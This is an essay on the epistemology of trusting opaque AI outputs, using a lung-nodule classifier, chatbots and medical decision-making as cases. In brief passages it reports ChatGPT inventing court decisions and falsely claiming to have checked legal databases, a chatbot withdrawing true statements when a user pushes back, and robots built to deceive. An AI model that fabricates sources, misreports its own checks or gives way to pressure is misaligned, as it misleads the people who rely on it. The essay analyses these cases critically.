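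Suppose a different, equally accurate program also labels the nodule malignant. If its errors are independent of the first program's, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms and repeat only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so the probability of cancer rises to about 78%.

Independence is essential, as Goldman shows with a short proof. Let H be the hypothesis that the nodule is malignant, and let X and Y be the two positive labels. The strength of the combined evidence is the probability of getting both labels if H is true, divided by the probability of getting both if H is false. That ratio breaks into two factors:

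P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The factor for X is 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the other program copies the first, Y is certain once X has occurred, whether or not there is cancer. The factor for Y is then 1/1, and the probability stays at 16%. It would also stay at 16% if the program copied the first only 80% of the time, regardless of the truth, because the factor would be 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. A program that confirmed 95% of the true alarms and half of the false ones would raise the probability only to about 27%.

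Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each is as reliable as he is. For agreement between two sources to add evidence, the hearer needs reason to think the second could have avoided an error the first made, perhaps because it used different evidence or examined the first source's reasons critically. A pathologist with a tissue sample meets that condition, but two networks trained on the same scans may not, and neither may two chatbots that learned from much the same text and found the same web page.

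### Judging a source one cannot check

Goldman thinks a novice can use five kinds of evidence when experts disagree: agreement from other experts, the experts' own arguments, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and other credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

A novice usually can't assess an expert's argument directly, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of superior knowledge, but he warns against reading much into a quick, smooth delivery, which coached witnesses also have. Signs of bias are often easier to find. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Nobody pays a nodule program for its labels, but the company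 that publishes its validation figures has a financial interest in them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes judge one without being an expert herself, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can assess later. Few people can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Similarly, a biopsy will confirm or refute many of the nodule program's labels. Many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as why an empire fell, have answers that cannot be checked in this way.

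In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) takes the relation between laypeople and experts as a model for using opaque AI. People reasonably plan evacuations around hurricane forecasts they could not reconstruct. Ross argues that transparency mainly serves to show that a source is trustworthy, so people may do without it if they can establish the source's trustworthiness in another way.

Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that the ordinary ways of judging what we read online work for chatbots. He asks only whether he could believe a chatbot as much as he believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. He then goes through five methods that people use to judge online claims.

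Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models what people write, not the world they write about. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult. This part of the argument is now the most dated. Chatbots in 2026 can search the web and link to what they find, so a lawyer can open the link and read the decision. Her ground for believing that the case exists is then the court's own record. Magnus asks why anyone who will consult traditional sources should bother with the chatbot, and one answer is that finding a decision takes much longer than checking it. But the lawyer has the court's record as her ground only if she opens the link, and reading that decision won't show her which contrary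 decisions the search missed. The claim that these systems model only words also looks doubtful now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, since text that merely resembled mathematics would not have passed the proof-checkers.

Magnus's point about style still holds. People who can write like physicists have usually learned some physics, so a reader can treat the style as a sign of knowledge. But training gives a chatbot the style whether or not the content is right. Citations may make this worse, because a paragraph full of links looks scholarly to a reader who follows none of them.

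Plausibility is a better guide to what to reject than to what to accept. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure label from his own papers, and it named the thesis's proponents as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader with no expertise can see that something is wrong, because the list omits Rudner and Douglas. But he thinks a reader cannot accept whatever sounds plausible, because a chatbot does not distinguish asserting from guessing. This is too strong as a claim about all chatbots, since developers can train a model to hedge more where it is more often wrong, though a user would need evidence that they had succeeded.

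A hearer can also test a source on what they already know and then trust it on the rest. This is reasonable with a human expert, because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ended exactly where the hearer's did. But ChatGPT could give a good account of inductive risk, the well-known topic the thesis belongs to, and then a terrible account of the thesis itself. Search helps when there is a page on the obscure point, but accuracy still varies between kinds of question.

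The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves the user little better off, and Goldman's proof shows when this is true. Asking again can expose an answer that changes between attempts, but not a mistake that the system makes every time.

Magnus concedes that his survey does not prove chatbots untrustworthy. A single reader can apply all five methods at her desk, but other people could also test chatbots systematically. He is sceptical of that too, because the rate of true answers depends on the system, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. This is still a serious problem for chatbots in 2026, but less so for the nodule program, since a hospital can keep using the version that the developers tested.

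### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Suppose the doctor has good grounds to think that the program reads scans better than she does. She has still looked at the scan herself, and it is not obvious what she should do with her own impression. Linda Zagzebski's answer, for human authorities, is preemption, in which the authority's word replaces the hearer's other reasons instead of being added to them. The argument is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgement can only make the result less accurate.

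Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether the same holds for machines. That presupposes that a machine can be an authority, and Rico Hauswald argues that some can. As Lange presents Hauswald's position, authority depends on function, so a source must be better placed to provide reliable knowledge but need not have beliefs. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems should not be credited with expertise, because expertise requires understanding, and reserves it for the combination of a system and a person who has mastered its use. For the doctor's purposes, whether the program has expertise matters less than whether it outperforms her.

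The track-record argument gives the doctor a reason not to overrule the program, but no reason to ignore her own judgement. Suppose, this time, that half of the nodules she sees are malignant, that she is right about 80% of them and the program about 95%, and that their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. When they disagree, the program is right about 83% of the time. A doctor who weighs both judgements correctly will therefore side with the program in every disagreement, as a preemptionist would, but she will be less sure of those cases and can order another test. A preemptionist could reply that people overrate their own judgement, so it is safer for them to discard it than to weigh it.

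Lackey objects that preemption would justify a parishioner in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who tells him that women are inherently inferior to men, since the parishioner would have to set aside all his reasons to the contrary. Lange adds that opacity makes the standard objections worse. An authority may have missed something the layperson knows, and a system's impressive record encourages people to assume that it has already taken everything into account. People can get stuck in a community with bad authorities, and a machine does not show the hesitation or incoherence that might expose a bad human authority. Finally, a doctor who sets aside her own reasons and accepts a bare label is given no other reasons to replace them.

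Lange therefore prefers a total evidence view, on which the machine's output is a weighty reason that the user adds to her own. In practice, the user should defer unless the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider. These exceptions are sensible, but the rule is closer to preemption with exceptions than to a total evidence view. Someone who defers completely until an exception arises is not adding reasons together, and a doctor following the rule would treat a disagreement between her own reading and the label exactly as she treats an agreement.

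Opacity causes trouble for both views. Suppose an old scan shows that the nodule was the same size four years ago, which suggests that it is benign, but the program analysed only today's scan. Under strict preemption, the doctor would have to ignore the old scan. She could ask a human radiologist whether he had seen it, but she cannot ask the program. If she instead adds the program's label to her own reasons, she risks counting the same evidence twice. A jagged edge she has noticed on the nodule may be what produced the label, and counting it again would be like treating a copied label as a second opinion.

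She can partly get around this, because she knows what went into the program, if not what happened inside it. The old scan was not part of the input, so she can safely add it. For features of today's scan, researchers could measure how often doctors and the program make the same mistakes, without examining how the program works. A chatbot's user is worse off, because the system has learned from a vast amount of text and may have searched dozens of pages before answering. About the only things the user can be confident it left out are facts about her own situation that she has not typed in.

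## The view that testimony needs a speaker who can answer for it

Whether the doctor adds the program's label to her own reasons or lets it replace them, she is using it as evidence. Some philosophers hold the assurance view, on which people normally believe one another for a different kind of reason. On this view, a speaker who tells you something guarantees that it is true, and the guarantee is a reason to believe it that differs in kind from evidence. If the view is right, a program that cannot guarantee anything can never give a reason of that kind, however good its record.

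### Giving one's word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an example from Kant. A man with no plan to leave town packs his suitcase in front of you to make you think he is going. He has given you misleading evidence, but he has not invited you to believe anything. If he says "I am leaving town", he invites you to believe it and takes responsibility for its truth.

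Richard Moran defends the assurance view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argues that a speaker who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this makes her words a reason to believe it. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, reads Moran as saying that the speaker's assurance gives the hearer a reason of some sort, but that whether it is a good one depends on other conditions, such as whether she is sincere and has taken proper care over the belief. Someone talking in her sleep assures nobody of anything, so on this view her words give no such reason, however honest and careful she is at other times.

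In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) describes the guarantee as an invitation. A man needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. If he thinks this gives him no reason at all to believe it, Hinchman says, he slights her. If he had only overheard her telling someone else, he could disregard it without slighting her, because she had not addressed him. He also would not slight her if he had just seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because he would then be doubting the watch.

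Hinchman holds that a speaker sincerely tells a hearer that p if and only if the hearer recognises that she, in asserting p, intends him to gain access to an entitlement to believe p through that very recognition. The hearer only has to understand what she is doing and trust her, without working out how often she is right about the time. The entitlement is provisional. If she tells him that it is sunny, but he knows that the window she is looking at is a realistic painting, he can trust her and still not believe that it is sunny.

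Telling people things also exposes a speaker to demands for reasons, which she may prefer to avoid. In another of Hinchman's examples, Stephen thinks that Anna was cruel to her mother, and knows that they will quarrel if he tells her so. He therefore remarks, as if to himself, that some of the things said that day seemed a bit cruel. Anna now has evidence of what he thinks, but he has not told her anything, so she has no special right to make him justify it. A speaker can also withdraw her guarantee openly, by saying "don't take my word for it" and naming a book where the hearer can look the matter up. Similarly, a company that prints a notice under its chatbot's answers, warning users to check them, declines to vouch for those answers, whether or not the chatbot itself does.

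Schmitt doubts that a speaker's guarantee by itself gives the hearer the right sort of reason to believe what the speaker says. He grants that it may give the hearer a practical reason to trust the speaker. A man might trust a woman who tells him it is noon because he doesn't want to offend her, but her feelings have no bearing on whether it is noon. Schmitt also rejects Moran's comparison between assurances and promises. A careless promise to weed the garden binds as firmly as a careful one, so someone who accepts it has good reason to rely on it. But a careless assurance that it rained in Portland gives no good reason to believe that it did, as Moran allows.

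Schmitt has the stronger argument. Sincerity and care make an assurance a good reason for belief because they make the statement more likely to be true, and someone who treats testimony as evidence would cite them too. However, the assurance view better explains why the woman feels slighted, and why people who have believed a falsehood think the speaker owes them something.

### The testimony gap

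The assurance view by itself leaves people free to believe machines, because Hinchman accepts that influencing someone's evidence is another way of giving her a reason. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a much stronger conclusion. Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady argue that, if so, a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything until some person takes responsibility for it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

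1. To assert something is to act, and whoever does it takes on a responsibility to justify the claim.
2. Only a moral agent can have that responsibility.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. Therefore machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
5. An output that nobody has asserted gives no reason for belief by itself.
6. Therefore a machine's output gives people a reason for belief only if somebody vouches for it.

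The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains what a statement means by what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who asserts that an object is made wholly of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium, and other people may hold her to this. Her assertion also commits her to acting accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child does not understand what the words call for, and so cannot really mean them.

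Sparrow and Flenady deny that machines are moral agents because people recognise remorse and suffering in faces, voices and bodies, and a machine lacks the sort of body that would let anyone tell real remorse from a show of it. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this reason is controversial, but point out that their larger argument works equally well for readers who deny that machines are moral agents on other grounds.

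They also argue that the gap already troubles people who have no name for it. Many people object to letting a weapon decide whom to kill. Sparrow and Flenady say it would be morally no better if the machine were only "telling" soldiers who the enemies were, by supplying a list of targets, and the soldiers routinely attacked them.

Premise 2 is less secure than Sparrow and Flenady suggest. A five-year-old who smells smoke, shouts that the house is on fire and runs outside understands what she is saying, though nobody would hold her responsible as they would an adult. So a speaker can apparently make an assertion without being a full moral agent, and it is not obvious how much moral agency she needs. Sparrow and Flenady say in a footnote that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured, but could not stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to. Other AI systems now drive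 cars and do stop at red lights, so the argument increasingly depends on responsibility alone.

### The parrot that squawks "That is red"

Brandom often discusses a parrot trained to reliably squawk "That is red" when it sees something red. The parrot has no idea that red things are coloured or that nothing can be red and green all over. Brandom says it functions at most as a measuring instrument, labelling things without describing them. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks.

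But Brandom allows that someone who hears the squawk can infer that something red is in front of the parrot, because the two are reliably correlated. Sparrow and Flenady repeat this concession without disputing it, and it is hard to reconcile with premise 5. If the squawk gives a listener who knows the parrot's record a reason to believe that something red is nearby, then an output that nobody has asserted can give a reason for belief, of the same kind that people get from smoke or a thermometer.

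Sparrow and Flenady reply that a squawk supports fewer inferences than a human report. When a person says that something is red, the hearer can use the statement itself as a premise and conclude, for example, that the thing is coloured. When a parrot squawks, she can use only the fact that it squawked. But this adds only one step to her reasoning. Once she has inferred from the squawk that something is red, she can draw the same conclusions, including that the thing is coloured and not green. She cannot, however, ask the parrot whether it got a good look, or whether the thing is crimson or scarlet.

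They might also say that a listener who draws the inference takes responsibility for it, so somebody has vouched for the squawk after all. They do say that when a person watches a machine's outputs over time and forms beliefs from them, she is responsible. She is, but so is a sailor who sees her barometer fall and expects a storm. If vouching means only taking this kind of responsibility, premise 6 is correct but doesn't count against trusting a machine, since people can vouch for it by relying on it with care. If vouching means that another person must stand behind the output, premise 6 is false for anyone who already knows the machine's record.

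The parrot has one sentence and the nodule program has two labels, so it is easy to keep a record of how often either is right. A chatbot can produce a sentence that nobody has written before, and its user can go only by how often its sentences of roughly that kind have been true. This makes the inference harder to get right, but it is still an inference from a record. Compiling that record also raises a difficulty for Sparrow and Flenady's claim that AI outputs have no conceptual content at all, because the people who do it have to read the chatbot's sentences as ordinary English and find out whether they are true.

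### What vouching adds to a known record

The doctor already knows the nodule program's record, and that a "malignant" label means about a 16% chance of cancer for a patient like hers. If the manufacturer now guarantees that the program is reliable, the chance is still 16%, unless the guarantee is itself further evidence. A company that has to pay for mistakes has a motive to look for them, so its guarantee might be some evidence that it looked and found nothing alarming.

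It also matters what the manufacturer vouches for. If it vouched for each label separately, it would have vouched for 500 false statements over the 10,000 patients in the earlier example. It can honestly vouch only for the true statement that the program gets about 95% of such patients right, which is different from the statement "this nodule is malignant". A radiologist could vouch for the second statement after examining the scan, but the doctor would then be relying mainly on the radiologist.

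Sparrow and Flenady think that a person who vouches for a machine needs reasons to think it reliable, though she need not understand how it works. If someone challenges her and she replies only that "the machine said so", she is excusing herself without justifying the claim. They suggest that it may be enough if she has observed over time that the machine is reliable, and her peers regard her as someone of sound judgement. Her justification then comes from the machine's record, and by vouching she passes that justification on to people who have not seen the record.

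Most people are in that position, and Sparrow and Flenady have an important point about them. People who think they are relying on a machine are usually relying on whoever tested it, approved it or bought it. A patient who believes the label because her hospital uses the program is trusting the hospital. Without such a person or institution, she would have no reason to believe the label, so premise 6 is close to true for her, though not for the doctor.

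Unlike a record, vouching also gives people someone to complain to and someone obliged to withdraw the claim and warn others if it proves false. Sparrow and Flenady compare this to the common law, in which later judges may overturn earlier rulings. A community can decide that certain people may vouch for a certain machine, and later decide that it was wrong to let them. For this reason they think that people can only plaster over the testimony gap and never close it. They add that an expert's word may not settle whether to use a machine. If police rely on a program to decide to arrest members of a minority they have long over-policed, the public can object even if the program is working "reliably".

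Sparrow and Flenady also worry about holding people responsible for outputs they had no way to check. Inkeri Koskinen has raised a similar problem about AI in science, and courts have begun to face it.

### Speakers without beliefs

Philosophers say that machines lack more than responsibility. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the usual refusal to count machines as testifiers. A testifier must intend to testify, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust in the demanding sense. Many philosophers have also held that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it herself, which requires her to believe what she says.

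Jennifer Lackey's example of a schoolteacher is the best-known argument against this last requirement. Stella is a devout creationist, but she thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence best supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she does not believe it. Lackey holds that Stella's pupils come to know this from her. If Lackey is right, a hearer needs the speaker's statements to be reliable, but the speaker need not know or believe them. Lackey defends this conclusion against Elizabeth Fricker in *Reliability and knowledge in the epistemology of testimony* (2015).

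One could reply that Stella only relayed knowledge from biologists, who did believe what they wrote. That reply would not help anyone who wants to exclude chatbots, since much of what chatbots produce also comes from people who knew what they were writing about.

Stella doesn't believe what she tells the class, but she can still answer for it. A pupil can ask her for the evidence, and parents can complain if she gets it wrong. Brandom would count her statement as an assertion, because for him asserting something means committing oneself to it, whatever one privately thinks. So her case removes one obstacle to machine testimony, the speaker's lack of belief, but leaves Sparrow and Flenady's objection in place. Freiman points out that Lackey herself says testimonial beliefs come from persons.

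In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, Wheeler (2020) argues that some robots can testify. As a reliabilist, he distinguishes testifiers from instruments, as sources of knowledge, by their ability to deceive. A sundial can mislead people but cannot deceive them. Designers can build robots that deceive, and Wheeler counts these robots as testifiers.

Wheeler is right that this matters to the hearer. If a source can deceive her, she has to consider its honesty as well as its accuracy. But being able to deceive does not make a robot answerable for deceiving. If a company builds a sales robot that lies about prices, the customers will blame the company. Wheeler's robots may therefore count as testifiers for a reliabilist but not for Sparrow and Flenady, who mean something else by the word.

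### A category in between

An earlier paper, Freiman's *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2023), proposes a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that people get from sentences produced by a non-human source. Freiman adds it because such sources fit neither of the existing categories, instruments and testimony. Philosophical accounts of instruments explain how a driver gets from the position of a fuel gauge's needle to a belief about petrol, but they barely cover sources that produce whole sentences. Accounts of testimony do cover sentences, but they assume a human speaker.

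The 2024 paper also defines "AI-testimony". An output qualifies if it states or implies a proposition, if an AI system generated and delivered it with no other person directly involved, and if receiving it feels much like receiving testimony from a human being. For example, when a virtual assistant looks up how many COVID-19 vaccine doses people have received and composes a sentence to report the number, that sentence qualifies. A defibrillator's spoken instruction to attach the sticky pads does not, because it is a recording. A text message from the user's brother that a phone reads aloud does not qualify either, because it is the brother's testimony.

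These distinctions are clear, but they do not help anyone decide what to believe. Under Freiman's definition as worded, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the statement is true. The definition does not require the system to be reliable, so taken literally it implies that a chatbot's lucky guess would give its user knowledge. Elizabeth Fricker's treatment of railway announcements is more useful. She calls an automated announcement "fake testimony", but thinks a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated has lost none of her grounds for believing the announcement.

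Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, makes a similar complaint about new categories in general. Bell would keep the ordinary concept of testimony, accept that it does not literally apply to AI, and reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers wherever the two are alike in the relevant ways. This is a sensible way to decide how far to defer to an opaque system, since people already know a good deal about deferring to experts, but a poor way to decide whom to blame for a mistake, because AI systems and human testifiers are not alike in the ways that matter for blame.

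### How the hearer takes the output

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, moves the distinction from the source to the hearer. Someone who keeps her clock ten minutes fast and sees it show 1:55 will believe that it is 1:45. People can treat human speakers the same way. Iizuka imagines a man who looks human and speaks ordinary English but sees every colour reversed. A researcher who has studied him hears him say that the sky is yellow, and justifiably believes that it is blue. She is using him as an instrument, which requires that his statements vary with the facts in a stable way, even if they are false.

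On this proposal, a hearer regards a source as a testifier when she takes its output at face value, and as an instrument when she infers something else from it. One person may do both with the same chatbot. When Iizuka had ChatGPT translate philosophy into Japanese, it repeatedly mistranslated technical terms such as "reliabilism". A user who has learned to expect these errors can correct them and justifiably believe that the result is a good translation.

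For outputs that a user takes at face value, Iizuka gives a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot's statement is true, and let *b* be the probability that the user judges correctly whether a statement is true or false. She believes the statements that she judges true and ignores the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement she believes is true is:

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

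If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the user judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the statements she believes will be true. If she judges correctly only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 69%. The high accuracy in the first case comes mostly from the user's own judgment, since she would be right about 90% of the statements she believed even if the chatbot's statements were as likely to be false as true. Iizuka admits that nobody yet knows how good people are at judging what AI tells them, especially if they unconsciously treat it as human.

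Many people do treat chatbots as human, at least in conversation. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that users argue with them, get annoyed when they are evasive, and accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a genuine correction, which people don't do with an instrument such as a thermometer. Petruzella has no survey to support this and relies on readers to recognise the pattern in themselves and in the design of the products, but it is surely common.

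A chatbot can arguably already do part of what answering for a claim involves. If a user challenges it, it can give reasons or withdraw the statement. But it may also withdraw a true statement because the user pushed back. And a withdrawal usually applies only to that conversation, so the next person to ask may get the original mistake. When a newspaper prints a correction, by contrast, it tells everyone who might have believed the error.

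### What depends on calling it testimony

Some philosophers allow a hearer to believe testimony by default, so if a chatbot's answers are testimony, a new user who knows nothing about its record might be entitled to believe them. Ernest Sosa, whose account both Freiman and Iizuka discuss, lets people trust their senses without prior grounds. For an instrument, however, he requires some basis for assuming that it is reliable, such as past success or somebody's word. The doctor has read the validation report, so she has that basis however philosophers classify the label, but her patient might not.

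The classification also affects how a hearer ought to behave. Iizuka recommends asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly, in slightly different words, to see whether it contradicts itself and to learn its habits. This insults nobody, though it would insult a colleague. Users can also publish what they find, which would be unkind if the subject were a colleague. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a speaker with a claim to her trust may be too polite to test it properly.

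If a radiologist carelessly tells the doctor that a benign nodule is malignant, he has wronged her, and she can demand an explanation. If the program gives the same false label, it has not wronged her, and perhaps nobody has, since she knew from the validation report that some labels would be wrong. If somebody is at fault, it may be hard to say who. Freiman borrows Helen Nissenbaum's phrase "many hands" for cases in which so many people contributed to a result that no single person is clearly to blame.

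A manufacturer can answer for the label by paying if a court orders it to, but it may not be able to answer for it by giving reasons. When a patient questions a radiologist's diagnosis, the radiologist can point to the jagged edge that worried him. If she asks the manufacturer what in her scan looked malignant, it may be as unable to tell her as the program is.

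## The view that justified trust needs an explanation

Some writers think the doctor should not use the label if nobody can say what in the patient's scan looked malignant, however good the program's record. Holm (2023) defends a version of this position in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* and contrasts it with its main rival. Under what he calls the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output in a medical decision only if someone gives her an explanation, produced after the output, that lets her understand why the system gave it. Under the Validation View, she is justified in using the output if the system has passed validation to the safety and reliability standards for drugs and medical devices.

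The Explanation View states a necessary condition for justified trust and the Validation View a sufficient one, so they conflict only when a validated system gives an output without an explanation, as the nodule program does. One can also reject both views. The doctor who had read the validation report still needed to know the base rate of cancer among patients like hers, so validation was not quite enough, but she did not need an explanation.

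Clinicians often hesitate to act on unexplained outputs. Holm quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who imagines a developer complaining that "the doctor just won't accept that". This hesitation matters to anyone who wants hospitals to use such programs, but it doesn't show that the doctors are right. Holm looks for a justification in how doctors and patients are supposed to make decisions together.

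### A patient who asks why

In shared decision-making, a clinician gives the patient the best available evidence and helps her weigh the options in light of her own values. Holm argues that an unexplained output can make this impossible. His main example comes from *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, in which Bjerring and Busch imagine a network that is more accurate than any human expert on an aggressive type of breast cancer, so that doctors would normally be obliged to follow it. The network ranks the possible treatments for a patient called Mary by their likelihood of success, with surgical removal of both breasts far ahead of chemotherapy and hormonal treatment.

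Mary's doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment. But he cannot tell her why the AI system scored surgery so much higher, because nobody can reconstruct how it ranked the treatments and researchers do not understand this type of cancer well. Suppose Mary strongly prefers the hormonal treatment. Bjerring and Busch think she cannot make an informed choice unless she knows why it scored so low. Holm agrees that telling her how accurate the system is would not be enough.

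Mary's question is fair, but she needs an explanation of why the treatment would fail, whereas the Explanation View requires an explanation of why the system produced its output. If an oncologist told her that hormonal treatment works only on tumours with hormone receptors, and that hers has none, she would understand why it would probably fail, even if the network had ignored the receptors. If an engineer instead gave her the exact formula behind the ranking, she might learn nothing about her cancer. Bjerring and Busch themselves suggest that such a network might combine a patient's education, her distance to work, her coffee consumption, her hair colour and her holidays in Italy.

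It is also debatable whether she needs even that much. London points out that patients take drugs such as lithium even though no one can explain how they work. Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor who prescribes an unexplained drug still knows who took part in the trials and how researchers measured the effect, and so can answer some of the patient's questions. However, the doctor could know the same things about a well-validated network.

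A better reason to treat Mary's case differently is that a drug trial compares people who received the drug with similar people who did not. A network trained on old medical records might rank surgery highly in part because surgeons tended to operate on healthier women. Bjerring and Busch rule this out by assuming that the network is accurate, but a real patient could not make that assumption. The remedy would be a trial comparing women whose doctors followed the ranking with women whose doctors did not. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly argues that rigorous validation can largely provide the kind of explainability that patients and physicians need to make autonomous decisions.

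Holm accepts that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system simply because validation has shown it to be accurate, and says that more is required when the principles of shared decision-making apply. The Explanation View as he words it has no such exception, so he is defending a much narrower claim, that doctors need explanations for decisions they ought to make together with their patients.

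He also argues that no output can settle what a doctor should do, because that depends partly on what the patient values. A treatment might, for example, prevent her from doing something she considers very important to her quality of life. This is correct, but an explanation of the output would not reveal her values either, so the doctor has to ask her.

People already accept unexplained AI outputs in Danish breast cancer screening. *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* (Jensen and Bjerring, 2026) describes the process. Two readers normally assess each mammogram independently, and if they disagree, the case goes to a conference for a third reading. In the Capital Region, an AI system gives each mammogram a risk score from 0 to 100 and replaces the first reader when the score is 42 or lower. The second reader cannot question the system's assessment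 because she does not see it. She also cannot simply overrule it, because any disagreement sends the case to the conference.

Jensen and Bjerring, one of whom also devised Mary's case, defend this use of AI by citing a shortage of radiologists and the distress of women waiting for results. They rely rather heavily on the Danish health service's acceptance of it, which is weak evidence that it is right. But screening differs from Mary's decision in important ways. It only determines whether a woman should come back for more tests, and a second reader provides a check that does not depend on understanding the system. The doctor with the nodule label is in a similar position if she uses it to order a biopsy, but her position would be much closer to that of Mary's doctor if she were deciding whether to remove part of a lung.

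### Believing an output and acting on it

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020), Smart, James and colleagues accept that a reliable system can justify a belief without any explanation. An expert bird-watcher can recognise a flycatcher without being able to say exactly how she does it, and they think a well-trained network can be just as good a source. But they deny that reliability can morally justify using a system for decisions that may change the course of someone's life. They think such use is justified only if the decision can be contested and a human is accountable for it.

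Their main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely prisoners are to commit another crime. A prisoner cannot argue with his score or tell the program about extenuating circumstances. The program may be right about how many of 10,000 similar prisoners the police will arrest again, but no one can learn from it why this man in particular would be one of them. Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing an output from acting on it, but their concern is the harm a treatment might do. Smart and colleagues would object even to a beneficial decision procedure if the people subject to it could not challenge the results.

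An opaque model's inputs can still be contested, although Smart and colleagues say that its opacity rules this out. The prisoner may not know how the program weighs a past conviction, but if he can see his file, he can point out that the conviction belongs to another man with the same name. A parole board can also listen to his circumstances and depart from the score. Smart and colleagues should welcome both, since they recommend surrounding such programs with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper". They also think that demands for explainability are probably misplaced when the worry is only whether to believe the output. Their argument is therefore a good objection to the Validation View, at least where a decision has serious consequences, but it does little to support the Explanation View.

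In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Angjelin Hila worries about what happens to people who rely on correct answers. Someone can accept that there are infinite numbers of different sizes because mathematicians have proved it, or she can follow the proof. She has what Hila calls reflective knowledge, which includes a grasp of the reasons, only if she follows the proof. If a chatbot is nearly always right, people have less incentive to learn the reasons. Hila predicts that over time fewer of them will be able to notice errors, and that the systems will have less reliable human work to learn from.

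Hila offers no measurements of this, and concedes that if knowledge stagnated, people might gain new incentives to reason for themselves. Even if the erosion does happen, it would be a drawback of relying on AI systems in general, not a reason to think the doctor is wrong to believe this particular label. Following the Explanation View would not prevent the erosion either. Hila concludes that people's grasp of reasons would erode even if researchers made such systems explainable. A doctor who can get an explanation whenever she wants one has no more incentive to learn to read scans than a doctor who can get a label. Hospitals could do more to prevent the erosion by having radiologists read some scans without the program.

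### What an explanation might provide

Mary, the prisoner and Hila's readers all seem to need an explanation, but they need different things from it. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) notes that there is still no agreement on what counts as an explanation when AI is used for diagnosis. When deciding whether to trust a system's claim, it helps to separate the evidence for the claim, what caused the system to make it, and reasons that the affected person can contest.

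Suppose the scanner in the hospital's cancer clinic leaves a small mark in the corner of every image. Most people scanned there have cancer, so the program has learned to treat the mark as a sign of malignancy. The mark changes this patient's label from benign to malignant. A new feature of the program adds a sentence to each label, and this patient's reads "the nodule has a jagged edge".

To provide **evidence for the claim**, an explanation must state facts about the nodule that make cancer more likely, and the doctor must be able to check them. The sentence about the edge does this, because she can see on the scan that the edge is jagged and recall that cancers often look like that. It is evidence even though the mark produced the label, just as Claude's account of carrying the one described a sound way to add even though Claude had not added that way. But the sentence does not give the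 cause of the label. It gives the patient nothing to object to, because the edge is jagged, and it hides the mark, which she could have objected to.

Mary needs this kind of explanation because she wants to know why one treatment would work better than another. Hila wants people to keep this kind of explanation too. Neither of them has to get it from the system. A textbook or an oncologist could explain it just as well, and in Mary's case probably better.

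**The cause of the output.** In this sense, an explanation must identify what in the input the label depended on, so that without it the label would have been different. Learning about the mark would help the doctor a great deal, because she already knew that her patient had come from the cancer clinic and would realise that the label added little. But suppose engineers traced another patient's label to a weighted sum of 1,200 measurements of the image's texture. That could be a completely accurate account of why the program produced the label, yet the doctor could not tell whether the measurements had anything to do with cancer, and the patient would have no idea what to challenge.

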